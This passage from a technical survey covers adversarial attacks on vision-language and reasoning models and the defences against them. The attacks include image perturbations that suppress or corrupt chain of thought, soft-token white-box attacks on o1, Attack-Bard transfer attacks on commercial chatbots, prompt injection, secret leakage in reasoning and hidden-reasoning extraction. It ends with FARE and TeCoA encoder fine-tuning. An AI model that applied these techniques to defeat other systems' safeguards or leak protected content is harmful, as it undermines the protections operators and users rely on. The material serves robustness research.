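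On MiniGPT4, attacking the reasoning worked less well than attacking the answer alone. On A-OKVQA, the rationale attack left 29.06% of answers correct, compared with 16.06% for the answer attack, and the gap was wider for the 13-billion-parameter version. The stop-reasoning attack was the strongest of the three in every row of the table, but sometimes only slightly. On ScienceQA, it left the 13-billion-parameter version with 30.89% of answers correct, compared with 33.78% for the answer attack.

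The choice of questions exaggerates the benefit of chain of thought, especially for OpenFlamingo. Without chain of thought, that model answered only about 35% of the selected questions correctly on unaltered images. On A-OKVQA, its accuracy under attack was 3.52%, about a tenth of its original accuracy. With chain of thought, its accuracy under the answer attack was 11.14%, but almost all of the apparent improvement comes from higher accuracy before the attack. On ScienceQA, a benefit remains after adjusting for accuracy on unaltered images.

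This choice of questions also favours the stop-reasoning attack. Just stopping OpenFlamingo from reasoning, without misleading it in any other way, would probably lower its accuracy from 100% to about 35%. The same change would lower LLaVA's accuracy on A-OKVQA by only about 8 points. LLaVA's fall to 12% is therefore much better evidence that the attack also misled the model about the answer.

Chain of thought protected the model better when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. Wang and colleagues picked a wrong answer letter at random for each question and tried to make MiniGPT4 choose it. On A-OKVQA they succeeded 86.92% of the time without chain of thought and 62.84% of the time with it, even when they used the stop-reasoning attack. On ScienceQA the figures were 85.27% and 64.91%.

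### Why the reasoning helped

An attacker who wants the model to reason and then answer wrongly usually has to change the reasoning too. When attacks on the answer succeeded, the reasoning had also changed in all of MiniGPT4's outputs, 97.89% of LLaVA's and 84.25% of OpenFlamingo's, although the loss did not target the reasoning. A model that has just written that a picture shows books will tend to choose "books" as its answer.

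The rationale attack is meant to exploit this connection, but its loss rewards any change in the wording. Wang and colleagues examined 100 outputs per model and separated changes to the words that decide the answer from changes to other words. Successful attacks had usually changed the deciding words. In one failed attack, much of the reasoning changed, but the word "books" remained and the model still answered correctly. As in some of the evaluations that Tramèr and colleagues criticised, a high loss did not mean a wrong answer. An attacker who knew which words mattered could target them, but Wang and colleagues note that they are hard to identify precisely.

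The benefit nearly disappeared on simple tasks. When the task was only to assign an image to one of 4, 8 or 16 classes, the answer attack reduced accuracy to between 1% and 4%, even with chain of thought. Here the reasoning mostly describes the object and then names it. If the attack makes the model misidentify the object, the description and the name probably change together, and the reasoning contains no independent fact that could expose the error.

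For example, one model described an altered picture of a panda as a black-and-white photograph of a bison, and then answered "bison". Calling the photograph black-and-white explained away the animal's colouring, which was the best clue that the answer was wrong. A person who read the explanation without seeing the picture would have had no reason to doubt it.

Some of the measured benefit may also reflect weaknesses in the attack. With MiniGPT4 on ScienceQA, the answer attack left 31.51% of answers correct at a budget of 16/255 but only 25.55% at 8/255. The larger budget allows every image the smaller one does, so the attack at 16/255 must have missed harmful images. A likely cause is that the attack relied on out-of-date reasoning text between refreshes, which makes the gradient less accurate when the reasoning is changing. Each attack also ended as soon as the quick calculation showed a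 wrong letter. A determined attacker would have resumed if the model's full written answer was then correct, but these attacks did not.

The stop-reasoning attack avoids much of this difficulty because its template is short and identical for every question, so there is no long text to go out of date. Its advantage over the other two attacks may therefore come partly from being easier to optimise.

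### Whether the model reasons also depends on the image

A model can answer after many different pieces of reasoning, or after none. If r is any possible reasoning text, including an empty one, the probability of answer a on the altered image is

P(a | x + δ, p) = Σᵣ P(r | x + δ, p) · P(a | r, x + δ, p)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes r, and the second is the probability that it then answers a. Both depend on the pixels. The rationale attack tries to raise the first factor for misleading texts. The stop-reasoning attack raises it for the empty text, so that the model answers without chain of thought. The table shows that a model without chain of thought has little resistance to attack.

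Making the model skip its reasoning requires little control over the output, because whether it reasons depends largely on its first few tokens. If it begins with the answer sentence, it has already skipped the reasoning. On A-OKVQA, MiniGPT4 reasoned in only 5.35% of cases after the stop-reasoning attack, although the prompt explicitly told it to reason first. Those cases may explain part of the gap between the 2.87% accuracy in this test and the 0.76% without chain of thought. Wang and colleagues also point out that the two tests used different prompts.

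A defence that relies on reasoning must also ensure that the model still reasons under attack. If the model decides whether to reason, and an attacker can change that decision through the image, then accuracy measured while the model reasons applies only to cases where the attacker leaves the decision alone. The same applies to other optional protective steps, such as zooming in on a suspicious region or checking an answer, because the attacker can look for an image that makes the model skip them.

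Defenders could instead watch for missing reasoning. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a "Think Less" attack that uses text to shorten a model's reasoning, and suggests flagging cases where the model does unusually little computation. Wang and colleagues report that a simple check of the output raised too many false alarms in their setting, because easy images don't need any reasoning.

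### Forcing the model to reason

A system can also set a minimum number of reasoning tokens instead of letting the model decide when to stop, as budget forcing does in *s1* (2025). If the model is about to end its reasoning before that minimum, the decoding software blocks the end marker and can add the word "Wait", after which the model continues. No image can switch this rule off, because it does not depend on the model's probabilities.

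Such a rule would block the stop-reasoning attack in its original form. Wang and colleagues did not test one, but their other two attacks roughly indicate its potential benefit, since neither tries to shorten the reasoning. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA's accuracy under the strongest remaining attack would be about 22% instead of 12%, and MiniGPT4's about 16% instead of 3%. On ScienceQA, LLaVA's would be about 49% instead of 22%. These gains are worthwhile for a small software change, but the estimates are for an attacker who doesn't respond to the rule. A white-box attacker who knows the rule can include the forced text in the optimisation. One obvious objective would be to make the model state a wrong answer in its first sentence and use the remaining tokens to defend it.

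A newer experiment suggests that the attacker may not need to control the reasoning. Chen and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in text, with a perturbation limit of only 4/255. Their loss raises the probability of a wrong answer at the punctuation mark that ends the question, before the model has begun to reason, and contains no term for shortening the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 42% to 8.67% on V*, a test of finding small details in images, and from 72.67% to 10.89% on MMVP, another test of visual perception. Models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text mostly did even worse. Each sample had only 100 to 150 questions, but these falls are far too large to be chance. Forcing the model to write more would not undo the bias towards a wrong answer that the image had already created.

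The forced text may also have little influence on the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first replaced the reasoning with a short, uninformative thought. Across five sets of questions about spatial relations and counting, accuracy changed by less than two points in 21 of 25 comparisons, and the two largest changes were improvements. When they started the reasoning with a false statement, accuracy dropped substantially. Many of the answers that remained correct contradicted the reasoning before them, and the models that best resisted the false start contradicted themselves most often. These models seem to have resisted partly by ignoring what they had written. A minimum reasoning length would do little to protect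 such a model, because its answer depends only loosely on its reasoning.

Reasoning matters when a question combines several visual judgements. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) tested four current open models on unaltered images. Without reasoning, the models averaged 87% to 91% on simple judgements such as an object's colour or position. When they had to decide which side of a picture contained more red circles among partly hidden shapes, they averaged 58.6% without reasoning and 75.5% with it. But the models could often answer correctly well before they stopped reasoning. On two general benchmarks, using a detector to end the reasoning once the answer seemed ready shortened the reasoning by about three quarters and raised accuracy by about three points. Forcing models to reason for a long minimum length would therefore often add text after they could already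 answer correctly. An attacker who changes how the model perceives colours or shapes also corrupts the facts that the reasoning combines.

Generating more text cannot correct those facts, because the image vectors stay the same. In a transfer attack reported in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected suspicious marks in the picture and still gave the answer the attacker wanted. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that forcing the open model InternVL 3.5 to reason for longer significantly improved its accuracy on transferred images only after they had made its vision encoder more robust.

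Some models look at the image again as they reason. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025) studies a method in which the model crops the most relevant region and encodes it alongside the full image. Cropping gave higher accuracy on damaged images in 79 of 96 comparisons, which covered both white-box attacks and ordinary corruptions such as blur. However, models that used cropping lost a larger share of their original accuracy, 26.3% on average compared with 18.6% without it. On TextCaps, a dataset about text in photographs, cropping raised LLaVA's accuracy on clean images by almost 10 points, but PGD reduced accuracy to 19% with or without cropping.

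Some of the attacks in that study were clearly weak. One raised LLaVA's accuracy on a dataset of bird photographs from 58% to 64%. The study also used the same attack strategy with and without cropping, so it did not test whether an attacker could make the model crop the wrong part of the picture.

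## OpenAI's test of longer reasoning on adversarial images

The models that Wang and colleagues attacked wrote only a few sentences before answering. OpenAI's o1 models write much longer chains of thought, and OpenAI can roughly control how much reasoning it requests. In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI used this control to test whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. Their paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, is the best-known evidence for reasoning as a defence. Most of its experiments use text, where the effect is often large. Its one experiment on images found a much smaller effect and used images that nobody had optimised against the model.

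### The proposal and its conditions

Adversarial training requires a developer to decide in advance which alterations to train on, and an attacker can choose others. Making models larger has also done little for robustness. Zaremba and colleagues proposed leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model more inference-time compute, which improves o1's answers in general. Because this requires no knowledge of the attack, it might work against unforeseen attacks too. It also tends to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs, whereas adversarial training often lowers it.

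They list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can divide its input into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data.
2. Safety specifications exist that state what the model may do and how it should resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows these specifications, from its training or from the prompt.
4. The model can apply them to particular cases, including inputs unlike anything in its training data.

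They argue that longer reasoning helps only with the fourth and does not fully solve it. They compare the model to a judge, who may rule better with more time to think but does not write the law.

OpenAI's main text task satisfies the first three conditions almost by design. The prompt contains an instruction to ignore everything between two tags and solve the maths problem that follows. The attacker can write anything between the tags except a closing tag, so the model can locate the attacker's text exactly and has an explicit rule to ignore it.

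### Results on text

In these maths tasks, the attacker tried to make o1-preview or o1-mini answer 42, or give the correct answer plus one or multiplied by seven. Some attacks filled the space between the tags with examples of the desired behaviour. In others, a second language model made up to 25 attempts, adjusting each one after the last one failed. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the reasoning grew longer. Instructions hidden in web pages also lost most of their effect.

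The model was also harder for people to attack when it used more reasoning. Forty red-teamers, who did not know how much reasoning o1-preview was using, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between ranged only from 15.6 to 16.8.

Longer reasoning gave little protection when the policy was ambiguous. A request for help with wrongdoing can often be reworded as a general question about the same subject, and a model that follows its policy correctly may then answer it, however long it reasons.

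The only white-box attack in the paper used soft tokens. A language model normally converts each token of the prompt into a vector from a fixed list. In this attack, the attacker replaces some of those vectors with arbitrary ones and optimises them by gradient descent. Zaremba and colleagues first collected the model's own reasoning r on a set of training problems, then adjusted the soft tokens s to maximise

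log P(r, a* | s, p)

where a* is the attacker's answer and p is the rest of the prompt. They tested the result on new problems. More reasoning helped the model on nearly all tasks, but a handful of unrestricted soft tokens soon brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Some of the optimised vectors were more than 1,000 times as long as ordinary ones. When the researchers capped the length at the average for ordinary tokens, more reasoning again helped, yet enough soft tokens still worked well at every level of reasoning they tried. They also warn that the cap makes optimisation harder, so a better attack may exist.

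In one transcript of the attack, the model factored a quadratic correctly, noted that it should ignore the text between the tags, concluded that the answer was 259, and then answered 42. The attack left the chain of thought intact and changed only the step from reasoning to answer, so it is not clear that a longer chain would have helped.

The soft-token attack is the text experiment closest to a white-box image attack. A VLM's language model receives image vectors just as it receives soft tokens. An image attacker has less control over each vector, because the encoder must produce it from a picture within the perturbation budget, but has hundreds of vectors to work with. Zaremba and colleagues did not test the image version, and they name gradient-based attacks on image tokens as a subject for future research.

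An attacker can also target the amount of reasoning. The "Think Less" attack gave the models 64 examples designed to make them answer with little thought. It succeeded more often than an ordinary attack of the same length, in some settings by more than 25 percentage points, and worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often on the longest 5% of responses than on responses of median length, at all but the lowest level of requested reasoning. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and attribute it to unproductive loops, though harder problems may also have caused both the extra length and the failures. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI calls the evidence preliminary and lists this imperfect control over reasoning among the limitations.

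### How Attack-Bard was made

For the image experiment, OpenAI used pictures from an earlier project. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, set out to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, without access to its weights. They used three public vision encoders as surrogates: a standard vision transformer, CLIP, and the encoder from a VLM called BLIP-2. For each photograph x, the attack solved

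maximise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

where fᵢ(x) is the vector that encoder i assigns to the photograph. This pushes the altered image's vectors as far as possible from the original ones, without aiming at any particular wrong object. The attack ran for 500 iterations and used two techniques to improve transfer. One transforms the image's frequency spectrum during the optimisation, and the other favours weaknesses that all the surrogates share.

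Dong and colleagues tried 100 of these images on four commercial chatbots and counted an attack as successful only when the chatbot misidentified the main object. The attack succeeded on 22% of images for Bard, 26% for Bing Chat, 45% for GPT-4V and 86% for Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Bing Chat refused to describe another 30%. In a small trial with 20 photographs, using three surrogate encoders together produced four images that fooled Bard, while no single encoder produced more than one. A second method, which optimised images to make three open VLMs write a chosen sentence, fooled Bard only 10% of the time.

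The project's code repository, *Attack Bard* (2023), includes a larger set of 200 images made by the encoder method. Later papers use this set under the name Attack-Bard. Dong and colleagues never had Bard's gradients, so the images were a transfer attack even against Bard, although Zaremba and colleagues describe the perturbations as optimised for it.

### The image experiment

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images. The prompt listed the class labels, and the model had to choose the one that fitted the image. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. The researchers measured accuracy at increasing amounts of reasoning on three datasets: Attack-Bard, the unaltered originals of the same images (Attack-Bard-clean), and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered natural photographs that its creators selected because image classifiers tend to get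 them wrong, so it measures performance on difficult images rather than under attack.

Unlike the prompts in the text experiments, the image prompts included special instructions meant to direct the model's reasoning towards robustness. The paper does not give their wording, so other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly or tell how much the instructions contributed.

More reasoning generally raised accuracy on all three datasets, and the improvement was consistent on Attack-Bard. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that the benefit they found with text extends to images. They present the results as a graph and give no numbers in the text.

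McDonald and colleagues quantified the same results and drew a less hopeful conclusion. The attack succeeded on 46% of the images at the lowest amount of reasoning and on 39% at the highest. The success rate levelled off well above zero, whereas in many of the text experiments it had approached zero.

Both descriptions are accurate, since a small improvement can be consistent. It is less clear whether robustness improved, because accuracy also rose on the clean versions of the pictures. Every wrong label counts as a successful attack, including mistakes the model would have made anyway, such as confusing two similar birds. If longer reasoning only corrects some of those mistakes, accuracy on the attacked images will rise even though the perturbations do as much harm as before. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy is a better measure. In McDonald and colleagues' comparison, o1-v still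 performed far worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

The dataset is also small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On 200 images, a fall from 46% to 39% is a difference of 14 images. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about five percentage points. The actual uncertainty is probably lower, because both scores come from the same images, and a steady trend across several levels is better evidence than its two end points.

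The test images were not optimised against o1-v. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that they came from an attack adapted to other models, and suggest stronger image attacks as a next step. An attacker with o1-v's weights could start from these 200 images, keep those that already fooled the model, and run PGD on the rest within the same perturbation budget. The 61% accuracy at the highest amount of reasoning is therefore an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy on this task at 16/255.

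### Why the curve may have flattened

One possible explanation is that attacked photographs fail the first of the four conditions. In the maths task, tags separate the attacker's text from the rest of the prompt, but in an attacked photograph the perturbation is mixed into every pixel of the picture. A rule such as "ignore small alterations" therefore doesn't identify any part of the input that the model could set aside. Reasoning was supposed to help only with the fourth condition.

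A second explanation is that, in the standard design, the language model has only the encoder's vectors v to reason from. If y is the correct label and a is the model's answer, information theory gives the limit

I(y; a) ≤ I(y; v)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of reasoning can extract more information about the picture than the vectors contain. The limit does not prove that the attack has destroyed the necessary information, though. It may survive in a form that the language model does not know how to use, much as the middle layers of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifiers still represented a dog after the output had changed to a car. OpenAI has not published o1-v's architecture, so applying this explanation to it is an inference.

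A simple model shows how such damage would produce a plateau. Suppose that the attack has ruined the vectors for a fraction c of the images, so that reasoning cannot help with them, and that the model makes errors on the others at a rate e, which falls with more reasoning. The attack's success rate is then

c + (1 − c)·e

If c were 35%, a fall in e from about 17% to 6% would reproduce the observed change from 46% to 39%. Reasoning would then have removed nearly two-thirds of the errors it could affect, but the attack success rate could not fall below 35%. The two published figures do not determine c, because a smaller c and a weaker benefit from reasoning would fit them equally well.

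McDonald and colleagues tested the underlying idea by separating perception from reasoning. They asked three versions of LLaVA to describe the Attack-Bard images: the ordinary model, one whose encoder had light adversarial fine-tuning, and one that had undergone much more extensive adversarial training. They then gave each description, without the image, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to choose a label, either directly or after reasoning with a budget of up to 16,000 tokens.

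Extra reasoning did not improve Claude's accuracy on attacked images when the descriptions came from the ordinary model. One attacked photograph showed an American coot, a black water bird. The ordinary model described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" with or without long reasoning. The lightly trained model described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. The most robust model described a black bird that was possibly a duck. Claude chose "redshank", a wading bird, when it answered directly, and "American coot" when it reasoned at length.

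In this example, more reasoning helped only when the description was accurate enough not to rule out the right answer. Across the dataset, Claude did better with a robust model's descriptions and little reasoning than o1-v did with the most reasoning, though this is only a rough comparison because the two systems received different prompts. Describing a picture in a sentence also discards far more information than encoding it does, and LLaVA wrote its descriptions without knowing Claude's label options. The test clearly shows that a strong reasoner cannot correct a badly wrong description. It gives weaker evidence that a single model reasoning from corrupted vectors has the same problem.

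### Late reasoning makes little use of the picture

A third possible cause of the plateau is that the later parts of a long chain of thought depend mostly on text. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) examined this in open models, using unaltered images. They measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from earlier positions when it generates a token. Attention to the image peaked early in the response and then declined, while attention to the model's own previous words rose until it dominated.

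The researchers also tested directly whether the picture matters, because attention levels alone do not prove it. They let a model reason for 20, 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens, deleted the stored image vectors from every layer, and let it continue. Early deletion clearly reduced accuracy, but deletion after about 200 tokens made almost no difference. By then, the model had presumably absorbed the image information it would use into its representation of the text.

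Other studies report the same pattern. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025), removing the image partway through the reasoning produced a gap of only 2.2%. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) finds that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens across four benchmarks, and that larger models reach higher peaks.

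If this also holds under attack, a model that misreads the picture in its first few sentences will use most of its extra compute to build on the mistake. None of these studies used attacked images, so the link to the o1-v plateau is conjecture. An experimenter could test it by deleting the image vectors at different points while a model reasons about an attacked picture. If deleting them late did not change the attack's success rate, the attack would have done its harm early in the reasoning.

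Sammani and colleagues also found that reasoning helps much less with perception than with multi-step problems. The table compares direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on RealWorldQA, a test of perception and spatial understanding, and WeMath, a set of illustrated maths problems.

| Model | RealWorldQA, direct (%) | RealWorldQA, chain of thought (%) | WeMath, direct (%) | WeMath, chain of thought (%) |
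|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.54 | 72.03 | 57.76 | 74.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.25 | 74.64 | 66.03 | 79.43 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 64.18 | 54.64 | 61.32 | 69.54 |
| Molmo2-8B | 75.29 | 71.50 | 53.79 | 57.24 |

Three of the four models did worse on the perception test, while Qwen3-VL-8B improved. The researchers attribute the losses to long responses in which the model makes unsupported assumptions and then builds on them. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on RealWorldQA was 73.59% both with and without ordinary chain of thought. Naming the object in an Attack-Bard picture is mainly a perceptual task, which would limit the benefit of reasoning even without an attack. However, o1-v improved on the clean pictures, so these findings do not apply to it directly. Apart from GPT-5.2, the study's models were instruction-tuned and prompted to reason in responses of at most 1,024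 tokens, whereas o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

The later steps of a long chain of thought sometimes still depend on the image. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied three open models and found that correct chains contained repeated, brief rises in attention to the image. In incorrect chains, these rises were more often missing or badly timed. Blocking attention to the image at those moments reduced accuracy more than blocking it at other moments, and artificially increasing it in failed attempts recovered some correct answers. These findings are compatible with a general decline in attention to the image, because averages over many responses can hide such brief rises.

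Developers could therefore encourage a model to look at the image again. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that reinserting the image at regular intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. With an attacked image, a second look would usually supply the same corrupted vectors. It could help if the model had missed correct information the first time, but it could also reinforce the attack. The experiments used clean images, so they don't show which effect is larger.

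### When more reasoning creates more risk

OpenAI's text results also hold outside its own models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using budget forcing to vary the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a document contained an unrelated instruction, QwQ-32B ignored it about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. It avoided revealing a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, which matches OpenAI's finding about ambiguous rules.

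The prompts in these tests explicitly told the models to ignore instructions in the data or to protect the secret. Longer reasoning again helped models apply a clear rule to text they could read. It should also help with readable text in a picture, such as an instruction on a sign, if the encoder represents the text correctly. This is an extrapolation, since Wu and colleagues tested no images, and it does not extend to perturbations that corrupt the encoder's output.

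The trend reversed when they examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. They counted a failure if the chain of thought contained the forbidden content, such as the secret or a response to the injected instruction. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B against injected instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law and explain it with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a probability q of being harmful, whatever came before it, the probability that a chain of L tokens contains at least one harmful token is at least

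1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

With q = 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% for a chain of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000. Part of the result follows from the definition, because adding text to a chain cannot remove a failure that has already occurred, but the size of the fall is an empirical finding.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who injects an instruction usually cares about the final output, so the instruction may do no harm if it appears only in the reasoning. Leaked secrets and detailed harmful instructions are breaches wherever they appear. Hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. In a public competition, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

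With images too, whether an attacker can use the chain of thought depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal is to have a coot labelled as a duck, reasoning that mentions ducks is useless when the final answer is correct. But an attacker who wants harmful instructions can take them from the reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the reasoning does not prevent a white-box jailbreak, because anyone who runs an open-weight VLM can read it. Longer reasoning could plausibly make such jailbreaks more productive, but the text experiments did not test this.

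Models that call software tools while reasoning carry a further risk, because a harmful call can take effect before the model reaches its answer. Wu and colleagues tested this by letting open text models write tool calls in their chains of thought. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87%. The tools were simulated and the attacks were simple. An attacker could use an image to exploit a VLM with real tools in a similar way, since a single harmful call anywhere in the chain would be enough.

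## Making the vision encoder robust by fine-tuning

Longer reasoning can do little once an attack has corrupted the image vectors, so many defenders retrain the encoder until small pixel changes barely alter its output. Most later work builds on FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings, where an embedding is the vector an encoder assigns to an input. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) briefly trained a finished CLIP encoder on attacked images, then put it back into VLMs without changing their other parts.

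### Why defenders start with the encoder

Zini and colleagues' encoder-only attacks showed that an attacker can do great damage without using the language model. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered images by up to 4/255 to push the encoder's vectors away from their original directions, without using a question, a correct answer or the language model. Across three VLMs that use CLIP, the average captioning score on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, fell by 94.5%. Accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, fell by 75.7%.

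Many VLMs also use the same encoder and so inherit its weaknesses. When Schlarmann and colleagues optimised images against OpenFlamingo and showed them to LLaVA, LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two models have different language models and connect them to CLIP differently. With a FARE encoder in LLaVA, the same images did almost no harm. One robust encoder can therefore protect several models, and training it takes little compute because it is small.

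### FARE's objective and one training step

Let φ₀ be the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, and φ the copy in training. For an image x, the loss is

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. FARE looks for the weights of φ that minimise the average of this loss over the training images. It is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training, with a target vector in place of a correct answer.

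One training step runs as follows:

1. The original encoder processes a batch of 128 unaltered images and produces the target vectors.
2. PGD attacks the copy. In ten steps of 1/255, it looks for the perturbation of each image that moves the copy's vector furthest from the target.
3. The training software adjusts the copy's weights to bring the vectors of the attacked images closer to their targets.

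Suppose an embedding had only two entries and the original encoder mapped a photograph to (3, 4). If the attack moves the copy's output to (6, 0), the loss is 3² + 4² = 25. An update that brought the output for the same attacked image to (5, 1) would reduce the loss to 13. The next attack on that photograph starts from scratch against the new weights and may exploit a different weakness.

At the first update, the copy and the original are identical, so the distance and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0. The attack therefore needs a small random start.

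Schlarmann and colleagues ran FARE for two passes through ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs. With ten attack steps and one weight update per image, this comes to about 28 million image computations. OpenAI originally trained CLIP with 32 passes through 400 million images, or 12.8 billion image computations, so FARE adds only about 0.2% to the original computation.

FARE needs no labels because the target for each image is the vector that the original encoder gives it. The group used ImageNet to allow a fair comparison with an earlier method, and ignored the dataset's labels.

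The same target lets the new encoder replace the old one. The permitted perturbations include δ = 0, so the loss is at least the squared distance between the two encoders' vectors for the unaltered image. A low loss therefore means that the new encoder's vectors for both the clean image and its attacked versions are close to the original encoder's vector for the clean image. The projection and the language model, which learned to use the original vectors, can use the new ones without retraining.

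This argument has a gap, because FARE's loss covers only the class token, a single vector that summarises the image. LLaVA instead uses the vectors CLIP produces for the squares of the image, taken from the encoder's second-last layer. In early experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues found that training on all the vectors took more memory without improving the results. However, Mei and colleagues found that attacking the squares' vectors did more damage to undefended LLaVA, reducing its captioning score to 7.1, compared with 25.5 when they attacked the class token. FARE's loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee that it protects a VLM, so its protection has to be tested by experiment.

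### What TeCoA does with class labels

The earlier method was TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022. CLIP can classify a photograph without special training by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, TeCoA's developers recognised that ordinary adversarial training destroys this match between images and text. They trained the encoder to preserve it under attack, using the loss

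−log [ exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(s_k) ], with s_k = cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_k))

Here ψ is CLIP's text encoder, t_k is the phrase for class k, y is the correct class, and cos is cosine similarity. The loss falls as the attacked image's embedding moves towards that of the correct class's phrase and away from those of the other phrases.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this loss. It involves only ImageNet's class names, so training can distort how images relate to any other text. It also depends only on the vector's direction, so training can change the length arbitrarily, and VLMs such as LLaVA use the vectors without standardising their length. After training at 4/255, the average squared distance between the fine-tuned encoder's vectors for unaltered images and the original encoder's was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE.

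TeCoA kept ImageNet classification accuracy at 75.2%, close to the original CLIP's 74.9%, but reduced accuracy on car models from 77.9% to 37.9%. FARE scored 70.4% on ImageNet and 63.8% on car models. Averaged over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, clean accuracy was 73.1% for CLIP, 61.1% for FARE and 54.2% for TeCoA. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was almost equal, at 32.4% for FARE and 31.9% for TeCoA, so FARE's advantage here was mainly that it preserved more of CLIP's clean accuracy.

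FARE's performance still depends on its training images. On satellite photographs, which look little like ImageNet images, its clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, below TeCoA's 22.5%.

### FARE's results in a VLM

In their main test, Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the complete model with APGD-Ensemble. On question-answering tasks, they also tried to force fixed wrong answers such as "Maybe". FARE adds no randomness and does not block the gradient, so this was a direct white-box attack on the defended model. Captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. VQAv2 is a set of general questions about photographs.

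| Encoder and training budget | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, 2/255 (%) | VQAv2, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

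The improvement over undefended LLaVA is large, but an attack at 4/255 still removed more than half of the best FARE model's performance on both tasks. Training at the larger perturbation budget lowered clean accuracy on VQAv2 by about 6 points. The drop was larger on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures. Clean accuracy there fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, and an attack at 4/255 reduced accuracy to 10.9%.

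The scores also depend heavily on the attack. On OpenFlamingo with the same FARE encoder, the captioning score was 55.6 under an earlier single-precision attack at 4/255 but 21.7 under APGD-Ensemble, which ran in 40 minutes instead of five hours.

FARE did much better against attackers who wanted a particular output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen texts, including a false warning about vaccines and a link to a website, on 25 images each. They ran APGD for 10,000 steps because 500 steps at 2/255 had succeeded only 59.3% of the time even against the original CLIP. The longer attack always succeeded against CLIP. At 4/255, it succeeded in 3 of 150 attempts against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and in none against the one trained at 4/255. An attack counted as successful only if LLaVA produced the exact text, so these figures don't show that the captions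 were accurate.

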